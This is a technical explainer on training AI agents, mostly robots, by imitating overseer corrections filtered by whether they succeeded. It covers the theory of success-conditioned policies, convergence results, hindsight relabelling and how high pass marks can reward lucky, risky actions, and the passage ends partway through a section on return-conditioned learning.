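# Learning from overseer corrections filtered by whether they worked

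## Corrections, outcome filters and imitation

In learning from filtered corrections, an *overseer*, who may be a person or another program, watches an AI agent work and can take over from it or change its output. A *correction* (roboticists also say intervention or takeover) is what the overseer does or writes in place of the agent's own action. Developers keep the corrections that were followed by success, discard the rest, and train the agent to imitate the ones they kept. Most measurements come from robots, though developers of language models do something very similar with text.

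In *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), one robot arm has to pick up a thin moisturiser package and insert it into a base. Suppose the arm lowers the package slightly askew and gets stuck. An operator takes over using a second arm, whose joint movements the robot copies, then lifts the gripper and tries again. The package goes in, a person marks the attempt as a success, and the whole recording becomes training data. On a later run, the arm gets stuck in the same way and the operator makes a similar correction, but the package doesn't go in. Lu and colleagues discard that recording so that "suboptimal human corrections do not contaminate the training data".

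The overseer intervenes, someone labels the result, a filter removes the failures, and the agent imitates what remains. Describing these steps precisely requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, guided by scores. A *state* $s$ is the situation at one moment, which for the arm means its camera images, joint positions and instruction. An *action* $a$ is what the agent does next. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes these probabilities. An *episode* $\tau$ is one attempt from start to finish. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened. In the simplest case, it is 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 otherwise. The same terms apply to text. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) treats the text so far as a language model's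 state and the next token, a word or part of one, as its action.

*Behavioural cloning* is imitation by supervised learning. The training program searches for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability in the states where they occurred. An *outcome filter* is a rule that admits a recording to this training only if its result counted as a success. *Filtered behavioural cloning* is the two together, and it minimises

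$$-\sum_{\tau}\mathbb{1}[R(\tau)\ge m]\;\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the episode's total reward, $m$ is the pass mark, and the bracketed term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. (Robots with continuous movements often need a different loss in place of the logarithm, but the zero-or-one factor stays.) Because the failed takeover has a factor of zero, it does not push the policy away from the move that failed. The training data simply contain no trace of it.

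One more term is for whatever chose the actions in the recording: the *behaviour policy*. In an ordinary demonstration that is a person. With corrections it is a blend, which Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, write in essence as

$$b(a\mid s)=g\,h(a\mid s)+(1-g)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

Here $g$ is the probability that the overseer has control, and $h$ is the overseer's policy. Both may depend on the last few moments as well as the present one. An agent that clones such episodes whole therefore partly imitates itself.

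### What "filtered" leaves open

Two laboratories can both filter their corrections by outcome and still end up with very different data, partly because they may keep different amounts of each recording. Lu and colleagues keep the entire episode, so training includes the robot's clumsy approach that made the operator step in, as well as the correction. They partly offset this by logging more frames per second while the human has control. The pipeline in *DexHiL* (2026), built for robot hands, keeps only the stretch from the final takeover to the completion of the task. If the operator stepped in twice, the first correction is discarded even when the task depended on it.

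Training only on takeovers can help a model recover from failures but make it worse at the task from normal starting positions. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They restored in simulation the moments around the model's own failures and asked an operator to finish the task from there. Cloning the successful takeovers raised the model's success from fresh failure states to 51.9% on the first three of five difficulty levels, while equally long further training on ordinary demonstrations left it at 22.5%. But success from normal starting positions, across all five levels, fell from 43.9% to 14.0%. Part of this drop was due to slowness rather than forgetting. The operator's controller produced slow movements, the clone copied them, and many episodes ran out of time.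 A filter that checks only whether a correction succeeded does not remove slow ones.

Developers also have to choose how to determine which attempts worked. In simulation, this can be automatic. The filtered-cloning baseline in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) runs a robot policy 30 times per task, keeps the episodes that the simulator's success detector flags, and fine-tunes on those. On real robots, a person usually has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Lu and colleagues labelled attempts by hand, and when they used a trained classifier instead, success on the insertion task dropped from 80% to 60%. They attributed the drop to false positives, since the classifier may have labelled a rescue in progress as a finished job. With ten trials per data point, the gap could be as small as two attempts, so it is weak evidence about classifiers in general, but the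 explanation is plausible. When the outcome is a score, developers set a threshold, such as the top tenth of episodes by *return*, the total reward. For programming tasks, a test suite can provide the label.

That leaves the failures. Binning them is the simplest course, and some teams at least keep a log, as in *MoE-DAgger* (2026), where rejected attempts and retries stay on record but out of training. Li and colleagues logged 2,823 attempts and accepted 2,400. After a failure the operator went back to the same frame and tried again, so a starting point that took four tries enters the training set looking just like one that took a single try. (The operator also threw out some seventy attempts that had succeeded, so "accepted" is a little stricter than "successful".)

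Training can also give poor episodes less weight instead of discarding them. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that good episodes are often scarce, so a hard filter wastes most of the data. They sample from all episodes, with a weight that shrinks exponentially as an episode's return falls further below the best one. Failures can also serve as negative examples. The method in *ALOE* (2026) stores both successful and failed fragments and uses them to train a *critic*, a model that estimates how good an action is. Li and colleagues did the same in a second version of their training, giving the critic a reward of +1 at the end of a recovery and −1 at the end of one of the robot's own failed runs.

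### Where the practice came from

Early interactive imitation did not filter corrections. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed a weakness of plain cloning. A clone that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the states an expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ errors over $T$ steps, because one mistake can lead it into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples. In their algorithm, DAgger, the learner's policy acts while the expert labels each state it reaches with the right action. DAgger adds those labels to all the earlier ones and retrains the policy. Under their assumptions, the extra task loss then grows like $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ bounds the loss added by a single wrong action if the expert acts from then on.

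People are poor at naming the right steering angle for a car they are not driving, so *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the human decide when to take over. The human takes the wheel when the car enters an unsafe region, steers until it is safe, and gives control back. HG stands for human-gated. *Physical AI* (2026) surveys robot-gated versions, in which the robot asks for help in states that look unfamiliar or risky. In simulated driving among parked cars, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger or plain cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. It adds only the actions from takeovers to the dataset, and it adds all of them however the drive turned out, because it assumes the expert is right.

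A second line of work relied on outcomes instead of an expert. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) built on a 1997 framework by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. A simulated robot arm tries noisy movements, and the next policy is fit to them by regression, with each movement weighted in proportion to a transformed reward. If the weights are one for success and zero for failure, the method becomes filtered cloning.

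*Decision Transformer* (2021) used the hard filter to check another method, a network that trains on every episode with the return as an extra input and is given a high target return when it acts. Cloning the top X% of episodes by return tested whether the network was merely copying the best data. The paper did not present this cloning as a realistic method, because finding the best X requires trying out the resulting policies. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) adds the theoretical objection that cloning the top fraction $\rho$ of $N$ episodes learns from only $\rho N$ of them and discards whatever the poor ones could teach.

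The crude method has performed well. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) used a fixed cutoff of the top 10% for simulated walking and running and got an average score of 78.2, compared with 75.4 for Decision Transformer and 38.7 for unfiltered cloning. On two simulated arm tasks with pass-or-fail outcomes, filtering raised the success rate of cloning from 45% to 89%.

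Language-model developers arrived at the same procedure, which they call rejection sampling. The version in *Llama 2* (2023) samples several answers to a prompt, keeps the one that a reward model (a network that predicts human preferences) scores highest, and fine-tunes on it. The filter is relative, so the best of a bad batch still passes. How developers choose the prompts and the reward model is not well documented, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Russo treats all these methods as one and summarizes the shared idea as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed".

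### The practice in 2025 and 2026

Lu and colleagues combined the two approaches, using both human takeovers and a pass mark. Their insertion policy reached 80% after an hour and a half of training on the real robot, but scored zero without human corrections.

Other methods have moved away from the plain filter. RECAP, the method in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), combines takeovers with reward feedback and trains the policy with a tag for how good each action seemed. Two later adaptations label the robot's own actions by their estimated quality but always give human corrections a positive label. One is the retail-humanoid system in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), and the other is the version of RECAP used as a comparison in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots. Assuming that corrections are good is bold, given that Teegavarapu and colleagues watched eight people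 supervise a simulated robot and found their takeovers worse than ordinary human demonstrations. The humanoid system in *ROVE* (2026) instead models takeovers as mixed in quality and especially noisy just after the operator takes control.

Programs are also taking over some of the overseer's work. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned scheduler to decide when to leave the robot alone, when to steer it back towards a demonstrated path and when to run a scripted routine. Humans controlled the robot 0.77% of the time, compared with 54% under an earlier method that relied on a human operator.

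These experiments provide limited evidence about the effect of the filter itself. Lu and colleagues removed components of their system in turn, but their ablations include no run that also trains on the failed takeovers. Li and colleagues did not clone their rejected attempts either. Omori and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, but it involved no overseer. The analysis would also be hard to repeat on other people's data. Li and colleagues list seven other collections of robot failures and recoveries whose documentation does not state whether the makers kept failed attempts.

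Successes alone do not give a success rate. Suppose the training set holds nine recordings in which the operator yanked a stuck package free and three in which the operator eased it out. Yanking may work better, or operators may have yanked thirty times and eased three times, in which case easing never failed and yanking usually did. Either way, a faithful clone of the twelve recordings will yank three times out of four. Lu and colleagues raise a related concern that their own method may be biased towards high-variance outcomes in environments where chance plays a part. It remains an open question whether, and under what conditions, a model trained only on successful corrections learns which actions are most likely to succeed.

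## What imitating successes does to a policy

By Bayes' rule, a correction's share of the successful recordings is proportional to how often operators tried it multiplied by the fraction of those attempts that worked.

Write $\pi_0$ for the behaviour policy, whatever mixture of agent and overseer it may be. The *success rate* of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the probability that an episode succeeds if action $a$ comes next in state $s$ and $\pi_0$ chooses everything afterwards. The *value* of the state, $V(s)$, is the average of those success rates over the actions that $\pi_0$ takes there. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a clone of the successful episodes picks each action exactly as often as it occurs among them. Russo calls this the success-conditioned policy, $\pi_+$:

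$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=P(a\mid s,\text{success})=\frac{P(a\mid s)\,P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Cloning the successes therefore multiplies each action's old probability by its success rate and rescales the results to add up to one. The learner doesn't need to estimate success rates, because the filter discards more of the recordings of an action that often fails, which shrinks that action's share.

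If the twelve recordings of the stuck package came from thirty attempts at yanking and three at easing, yanking made up 91% of the operators' attempts and makes up 75% of the clone's. The clone still mostly yanks because the operators did, but filtering for success made it yank less often and raised its success rate to 47.5%, compared with 36% for the operators.

Suppose an overseer takes over 1,000 times in the same state. Half of the corrections are good and succeed 90% of the time, and half are poor and succeed 40% of the time, so the overall success rate is 65%. The filter keeps 450 good corrections and 200 poor ones. Good corrections now make up 69% of the data instead of 50%, and a perfect clone succeeds with probability $(450/650)\times0.9+(200/650)\times0.4\approx0.746$. All 650 recordings ended in success, but the clone fails about a quarter of the time because a correction that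 worked once can fail when repeated. Nearly a third of the recordings show a poor correction, which works only 40% of the time.

Only the ratio between success rates matters, so corrections that worked 9% and 4% of the time would also end up with shares of 69% and 31%. This means the filter has little effect when all the corrections already work well. If two corrections succeed 99% and 90% of the time, the second fails ten times as often as the first, but filtering raises the first one's share only from 50% to 52.4% and lowers the failure rate only from 5.5% to 5.3%. Most of the evidence about which correction is better is in the failures, which the filter discards.

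### Why a perfect clone does no worse

An action's *advantage* is $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, or how much better it is than the average action in that state. In these terms the formula becomes

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\left(1+\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right).$$

If the clone chooses the action in one state and $\pi_0$ chooses all later actions, the success rate from that state is the average of $Q^2$ divided by the average of $Q$, both taken over $\pi_0$'s actions. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the new rate is at least $V(s)$. In the example it is $0.485/0.65=0.746$, as before.

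Letting the clone choose in every state preserves the gain, because each action now leads to states where the chance of success is at least as high as before. If the robot gets stuck twice in an episode and faces the same choice of corrections both times, its success rate rises from 0.4225 to 0.557, an increase of 32%, compared with 15% for a single choice. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, had already proved this kind of improvement for reward-weighted regression, which uses the same update formula and weights actions by the return that followed them.

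Russo adds an exact account of how large the gain is. At every state, three quantities are equal:

$$\frac{\sum_a\pi_+(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)}{V(s)}=\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi_+(a\mid s)-\pi_0(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi_0}[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2}.$$

On the left is the relative improvement from changing the action in that state alone. In the middle is the *chi-squared divergence*, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Russo calls the quantity on the right *action-influence*. It measures how much the success rate varies with the behaviour policy's choice of action, relative to its average. In the example:

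- The relative improvement is $(0.746-0.65)/0.65=0.148$.
- The policy change is $(0.692-0.5)^2/0.5+(0.308-0.5)^2/0.5=0.148$.
- The success rates lie 0.25 either side of their mean, so action-influence is $(0.25/0.65)^2=0.148$.

A perfect clone thus moves only as far as the movement pays. The drawback is that it may hardly move at all. Russo's illustration is a two-armed bandit, a one-off choice between two options, where one arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505. A policy that picks each arm half the time succeeds at a rate of 0.5. After filtering, it picks the better arm with probability 0.505 and succeeds at a rate of 0.50005. Always picking the better arm would give 0.505, so filtering closes 1% of the gap. (With the 90% and 40% corrections it closes 38%.)

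### The optimisation problem behind the filter

Russo proves that the success-conditioned policy also exactly solves a trust-region problem. *Trust-region methods*, which include the widely used algorithms TRPO and PPO, search for the policy with the largest estimated gain among those that stay close to the old one. They need this limit because they estimate the gain in states that the old policy visited, and a very different policy would end up in other states. In Russo's problem, the distance between policies is measured by chi-squared divergence.

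In the proof for a single state, any candidate policy has the form $\pi_0(a\mid s)(1+u(a))$, where $u$ averages to zero under $\pi_0$. The estimated gain is the average of $u\cdot A$, and the distance is the average of $u^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain for a given distance is largest when $u$ is proportional to $A$. The success-conditioned policy has $u=A/V$, so no other policy as close to $\pi_0$ has a larger estimated gain.

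The theorem is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the size of the trust region is just the distance that the success-conditioned policy moves from the old one. Its substantive claims concern the direction of the move and the choice of chi-squared, which divides by the old probability and so heavily penalises making a rare action more likely. Under a fixed chi-squared limit, a small action probability $\delta$ can rise only to the order of $\sqrt{\delta}$. A limit on the more usual Kullback–Leibler divergence (taken in the direction that also penalises promoting rare actions) would allow the order of $1/\log(1/\delta)$, which is much larger.

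This matters for corrections because the best rescue may be one that the overseer seldom tries. If the example included a third correction that always works but occurs in only 1% of takeovers, with the other two sharing the remainder equally, filtering would raise the third correction's share to 1.5%. Filtering can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/V(s)$, however good the action is.

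Russo proposes the size of the policy change as a diagnostic. Developers can compute the divergence between the old and new models on held-out successful episodes, without running new trials, and a tiny value would mean that filtering has achieved almost nothing. For human corrections, nobody has a formula for the operator's action probabilities, so a developer would have to estimate them, for instance by cloning all the takeovers, including the failures. The equality also holds only for a perfect clone, and a badly fitted model can change a lot without improving. Russo leaves open how the measure behaves in large-scale training.

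### Filtered cloning and the policy gradient

REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises its expected reward. Let $\rho(\pi)$ be the overall success rate of a policy and $\ell$ the average imitation loss on the successful episodes. Russo shows that, when the model itself generated the data and training has not yet changed it,

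$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\pi_\theta)=\frac{1}{\rho(\pi_0)}\,\nabla_\theta\,\rho(\pi_\theta).$$

The first step of filtered cloning is therefore a REINFORCE step with a different step size. The two methods coincide if the developer collects fresh episodes after every step. If the developer instead takes many steps on the same batch, the later steps no longer follow the gradient of the current policy's success rate. They move the policy towards $\pi_+$ for the old data and stop there. When an operator supplied the decisive moves, even the first step is not a policy gradient for the robot, because the robot's own policy did not produce those episodes.

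A related result explains why the later steps can still be worthwhile. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that cloning filtered data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. With pass-or-fail outcomes, the bound follows from the inequality $x\ge1+\log x$:

$$\rho(\pi)\;\ge\;\rho(\pi_0)\left(1+\mathbb{E}_{\text{successes}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]\right).$$

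Here $\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)$ compares how probable the two policies make the actions in an episode. Cloning raises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the true success rate. The two sides are equal when $\pi=\pi_0$, and the gap between them grows as $\pi$ moves away from $\pi_0$. For the perfect clone in the example, the lower bound is 0.699 and the actual success rate is 0.746.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the kept examples, but tightening it carries risks. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) studies a scheme that gives more weight to examples to which the model already assigns high probability. It proves that the scheme's bound is tighter than plain cloning's, but also finds that the scheme lets the model drift. After training on 10,000 medical questions, a language model's average score fell from 31.4% to 29.2% under this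 scheme, whereas plain cloning raised it to 33.4%. When a penalty for drifting was added, the reweighted model reached 42.0%. On mathematics, however, the scheme easily beat plain cloning even without the penalty.

Discarding failures also makes training somewhat more stable. When the objective includes lowering the probability of failed episodes, it can keep improving without limit as that probability approaches zero, and the model may collapse along the way. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that removing the failures gives the objective an upper bound, which is one reason these methods are stable.

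### Repeating the filter

If one round changes the policy too little, one can let the clone act, keep only its successes and clone again. For a one-step choice, $k$ rounds multiply each action's original probability by $Q^k$ before rescaling. In the example, each round multiplies the odds in favour of good corrections by 2.25.

| Rounds | Share of good corrections | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.650 |
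| 1 | 69.2% | 0.746 |
| 2 | 83.5% | 0.818 |
| 3 | 91.9% | 0.860 |
| 4 | 96.2% | 0.881 |
| 5 | 98.3% | 0.891 |

Russo left open whether this process converges. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that it converges to the best policy among those that use only actions the initial policy already took. Štrupl and colleagues had proved that reward-weighted regression converges to the optimum if the initial policy gives every action some probability. They also showed that the error eventually shrinks geometrically, but not after how many rounds.

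Brun and Sun show that, for one-step choices, the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best success rate after a number of rounds proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In the example, their bound gives six rounds for $\varepsilon=0.01$, and the table shows that five are enough. The constant of proportionality grows without limit as the second-best action approaches the best. In Russo's near-equal bandit, closing half the gap takes 55 rounds, even with unlimited data in each round.

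For longer tasks with discounting, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor $\gamma$, their bound grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^p$, where the exponent $p$ depends on the problem and can be very large. If $\gamma=0.9$ and the best initial action is worth at least half the maximum in every state, the simplest version of their formula gives an exponent of about 98, which makes the bound useless as a practical estimate. The bound covers the worst case, and Brun and Sun expect that typical problems may converge faster. They still describe the rates as slow compared with value iteration and policy iteration, two standard methods that need on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds when they can compute values exactly.

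An overseer helps most with the fact that imitating successes can only reinforce actions the policy already tries. Filtering weights each action's probability by its success rate, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. If a robot never succeeds from some state, the filter has no examples to keep from that state. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' insertion policy, which scored zero without human corrections.

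But the convergence proof assumes that each clone produces the next batch of data. If the same overseer makes every correction instead, still choosing good and poor ones equally often, the gains don't compound. Each new batch starts from 50% good corrections, and training on it gives 69% however many times the developer repeats the process. If the overseer makes half the corrections and the latest clone makes the other half, the share of good corrections stalls at 81% and the clone's success rate at 0.805. To get further, either the overseer has to improve or the robot has to attempt more of the recoveries itself.

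### Relabelling failures as successes at something else

Some developers reuse failed attempts by changing the goal afterwards, which they call *hindsight relabelling*. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts the tape in the bowl instead. A vision-language model then writes an instruction that matches what the recording shows, and a separate query checks the match. *AgentHER* (2026) applies the idea to failed runs by language-model agents. It accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in the goal and two separate judge models both give high confidence that the run achieves it.

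These checks guard against wrong labels. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found a problem that remains when every label is right. They split relabel-and-clone training into two steps. The first pools the actions taken in each state, regardless of which goal the agent was pursuing, and the second reweights them by each action's success rate at the new goal. The reweighting is the safe update derived above, but the pooling can reduce performance by more than the reweighting improves it.

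The running example shows how if we add a second task, setting the package down beside the base. The good correction, A, ends in insertion 90% of the time and beside the base 10% of the time. The poor one, B, ends in insertion 40% of the time and beside the base 60% of the time. The overseer knows these rates and picks the better correction for the requested task 95% of the time, so insertion succeeds 87.5% of the time when requested, and setting the package down succeeds 57.5% of the time.

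If we now relabel every episode with whatever it achieved, and the two requests are equally common, the pooled data contain A and B in equal numbers. The clone's insertion policy then uses A only 69% of the time. Although all the labels are correct, its success rate drops to 74.6% at insertion and to 52.9% at setting the package down.

Eysenbach and colleagues give a similar example in which the loss is about 13%, and they prove that further rounds can make a policy steadily worse. In a simulated navigation task with two goals, the agent received one goal nine times as often as the other. With relabelling, it learned a near-optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, because actions aimed at the common goal dominated the pool.

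Pooling does harm only when tasks share states but call for different actions in them. When the actions are similar, pooling can even reduce noise. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, correcting for the pooling improved the median result by only 3%. The improvement was about 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the recorded actions, and about 62% when they skewed the goals. Their correction trains a second clone that ignores the goal, then uses the ratio between the two clones to reweight the original policy for each task. In the insertion example, that would raise success from 87.5% to 88.9%.

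*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated relabelling and cloning reaches an optimal policy when every action has a fixed result, and a nearly optimal one when results are almost fixed. In other settings, the method can be unstable. The problem also disappears if the developer cares about a single goal and requests only that goal when collecting data, which makes the method the same as ordinary outcome filtering.

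### The conditions behind the guarantee

The guarantee compares the clone with the behaviour policy, which is the robot and its overseer together when the data include corrections. Taken literally, it implies that the trained robot working alone will do at least as well as the robot with a person standing by. Reaching that conclusion requires four demanding conditions.

The label has to match the real objective. If developers filter by a substitute, Russo shows that the gain at a state, as a fraction of the gain from the true label, is

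$$\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal I}(s)}{\mathcal I(s)}}\times\operatorname{Corr}\big(A,\tilde A\big),$$

where $\mathcal I$ is action-influence and the tildes mark quantities computed from the substitute label. A substitute that separates actions more sharply than the true label can speed up learning. If its advantages correlate negatively with the true ones, the clone gets worse. When there are only two corrections to choose from, the correlation is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a label that ranks them the wrong way round always does damage. For outcomes scored between 0 and 1, Russo gives a safe conversion, which is to keep each episode with a probability equal to its score. Keeping everything above a cutoff is not safe in the same way, since it can favour erratic actions.

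The learner's inputs must also include everything the behaviour policy acted on. Russo notes that when several policies produced the data, the state may need to contain the whole history. Corrections always involve at least two policies, the robot's and the operator's, and a single camera frame may not show which was in control. Information that only the operator had is even harder to compensate for.

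The policy also has to carry on after the correction. The 90% and 40% success rates in the example depend partly on what the operator did next. Suppose instead that the robot has to finish the job itself, and succeeds 30% of the time after the first correction and 35% after the second. Filtering still moves the policy towards the first correction, so its success rate falls from 32.5% to 31.5%. A clone that perfectly reproduced the rest of the operator's work would avoid this, but it can't learn that work if the developer trains it only on short fragments of the takeover.

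Finally, the clone has to fit the successful recordings exactly or almost exactly. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a clone's imitation loss, summed over an episode, exceeds the lowest possible loss. Russo proves that the clone's success rate differs from that of the perfect clone by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $M$ is the largest value, over all states, of how often the perfect clone would visit a state divided by how often the successful recordings do. For text, $M$ is 1, but it can be larger where chance affects what happens next, because bad luck takes the clone into states that seldom appear in the successful recordings.

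Even with $M=1$, $\Delta$ has to stay below about 0.018 to guarantee that any of the 0.096 gain in the example survives. For a 500-token answer, that is less than 0.00004 per token. Real clones can do better than this worst case, but they can also do much worse than a perfect clone. Li and colleagues' robot model got worse from normal starting positions after training on takeovers that all began near a failure. A good fit to those recordings doesn't guarantee good performance from a normal start.

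## Luck, and risky corrections that happened to work

The improvement guarantee does not require successes to come from good corrections. A poor correction that works 40% of the time still produces recordings of success, and nothing in those recordings marks them as lucky. This does no harm if data is unlimited and the pass-or-fail label matches the objective. An action's success rate $Q(s,a)$ already averages over the chance events that can follow the action, so lucky successes enter the training set exactly as often as they should. Luck that affects every correction equally also cancels out. If a faulty grader fails 10% of all genuine successes, every success rate shrinks by the same factor and the clone's choices don't change.

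Chance causes four other problems. A high pass mark on a score favours erratic corrections, and a label that records only whether the task succeeded leaves out how bad the failures were. Either problem can make a clone worse than the behaviour policy, however much data the developer has. A small sample can do the same by chance, but more data fixes that. Successful recordings also contain too few of the unlucky situations that the clone will face. This makes the developer less likely to get a perfect clone, though a perfect clone would still do no worse than the behaviour policy.

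### High pass marks reward variance

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe an agent that chooses once among three actions. The safe action always pays 1. The milder gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and the wilder gamble averages −5. The recordings come from an agent that picks at random. If a developer keeps only the recordings with a return of exactly 1, two-thirds of them show the safe action and one-third show the milder gamble. A clone of those recordings averages

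$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17,$$

although the safe action would have earned 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the evidence against the gamble is in the recordings where it lost, and the filter removed those. A stricter pass mark can be worse still. If the wilder gamble ever pays more than 1, keeping only returns above 1 leaves nothing but recordings of that gamble. The clone then averages −5, while picking at random averages about −2.2.

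Paster and colleagues tested this with Decision Transformer, the network that trains on every episode with the return as an extra input. Asking it for a return of 1 is much like cloning the recordings that achieved 1. Besides the gambling problem, they used two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it has a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. The agent moves first, so it can guarantee a win by playing well, or it can stack four pieces on the right and hope the opponent doesn't block them. Half the recorded games come from a nearly perfect player and half from one that always stacks. If the first player always won and the second won one game in five, a sixth of the wins would come from stacking, which usually loses. The other game is a shortened version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random.

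| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are each method's best average returns, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-learning estimates the value of each action and deliberately errs on the low side. ESPER is the remedy Paster and colleagues propose. Their paper gives two figures for Decision Transformer at Connect Four, 0.8 in the main table and at most 0.2 in the text. A simpler network trained the same way scored 0.24, which fits the lower figure better.

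The problem had been easy to miss because the usual test tasks, such as simulated walking and running, involve almost no chance. Omori and colleagues found that cloning the top 10% of episodes beat Decision Transformer on these tasks. They mention the known failures on tasks that involve chance but did not test for them, so their good results for filtering are weak evidence of how it performs where luck matters.

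A high pass mark isn't always a mistake. Russo describes an example with 100 arms, each giving a random score between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine moderate arms average 0.5 but mostly score close to 0 or 1. The remaining arm scores close to 0.9 nearly every time. The behaviour policy picks arms uniformly at random, so the good arm starts with a 1% share. The table shows that share after filtering, when every moderate arm's score distribution has a shape from the middle of Russo's range.

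| Rule for keeping a recording | Good arm passes | Moderate arm passes | Good arm's share in the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability equal to the score | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Score above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Score above 0.9 | 58% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Score above 0.97 | 11% | 11% | 1.0% |
| Score above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

A pass mark of 0.8 beats the first rule, which Russo proves safe, because the good arm reliably passes and the moderate arms mostly don't. A pass mark above about 0.97 does worse than the first rule. The good arm rarely scores that high, but the erratic arms occasionally do, so the clone ends up worse than random choice. The developer can't tell from the filtered recordings whether the pass mark is above the turning point, because every remaining recording has an excellent score.

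A developer might score corrections by the time they take and keep only those that succeed within five seconds. A hurried movement that either works at once or knocks the package off the table may then pass the filter more often than a careful one that nearly always works in seven seconds.

### Scoring the behaviour instead of the result

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained to produce a requested outcome can do so reliably only if knowing that the outcome was reached would give no information about the environment's chance events beyond what the history up to that point already gives. A high return usually fails this test, since someone who knows that a gambler won can infer something about how the dice fell.

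ESPER therefore replaces each recording's own return with the average return of similar behaviour. It works in three steps:

1. A network sorts the recordings into clusters. Training rewards it when the cluster helps to predict the agent's actions, and penalises it when the cluster helps a second network to predict what the environment does next.
2. Another network learns the average return in each cluster.
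3. The policy trains on all the recordings, with the cluster's average as its input in place of the actual return.

In the gambling problem, each action can have its own cluster. The winning and losing rounds of the milder gamble then all get the label −2.5, and a request for 1 produces only the safe action. For the stuck package, every yank would get the same score, whether or not it freed the package. This method requires the failed recordings, so a developer can't apply it after throwing them away.

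The method also has to learn to predict the environment well enough to identify luck, and Paster and colleagues warn that the clustering may fail where it can't. Training two networks against each other is sensitive to settings, and different runs can produce different clusters. An earlier version of the theory was wrong because it overlooked that a policy may need to remember the whole history. The counterexample came from a rival method, *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), which likewise separates what the actions determine from what chance determines. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy conditioned on a high return in this way will achieve high returns.

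### Falling short is different from getting worse

These failures seem to conflict with Russo's theorem that imitating successes never reduces performance. Part of the disagreement arises because Russo compares the clone with the behaviour policy, whereas the earlier critics mostly compared it with the best possible policy.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* sets out when requesting a high return gives a nearly optimal policy. One condition is near-determinism, meaning that at each step the reward and next state match a fixed prediction except with probability at most $\epsilon$. Another is return coverage, meaning that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recordings from each starting state achieve the requested return. (The request also has to shrink by whatever reward the agent has already collected.) Over $H$ steps, with rewards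 between 0 and 1, the achieved average then falls below the requested return by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

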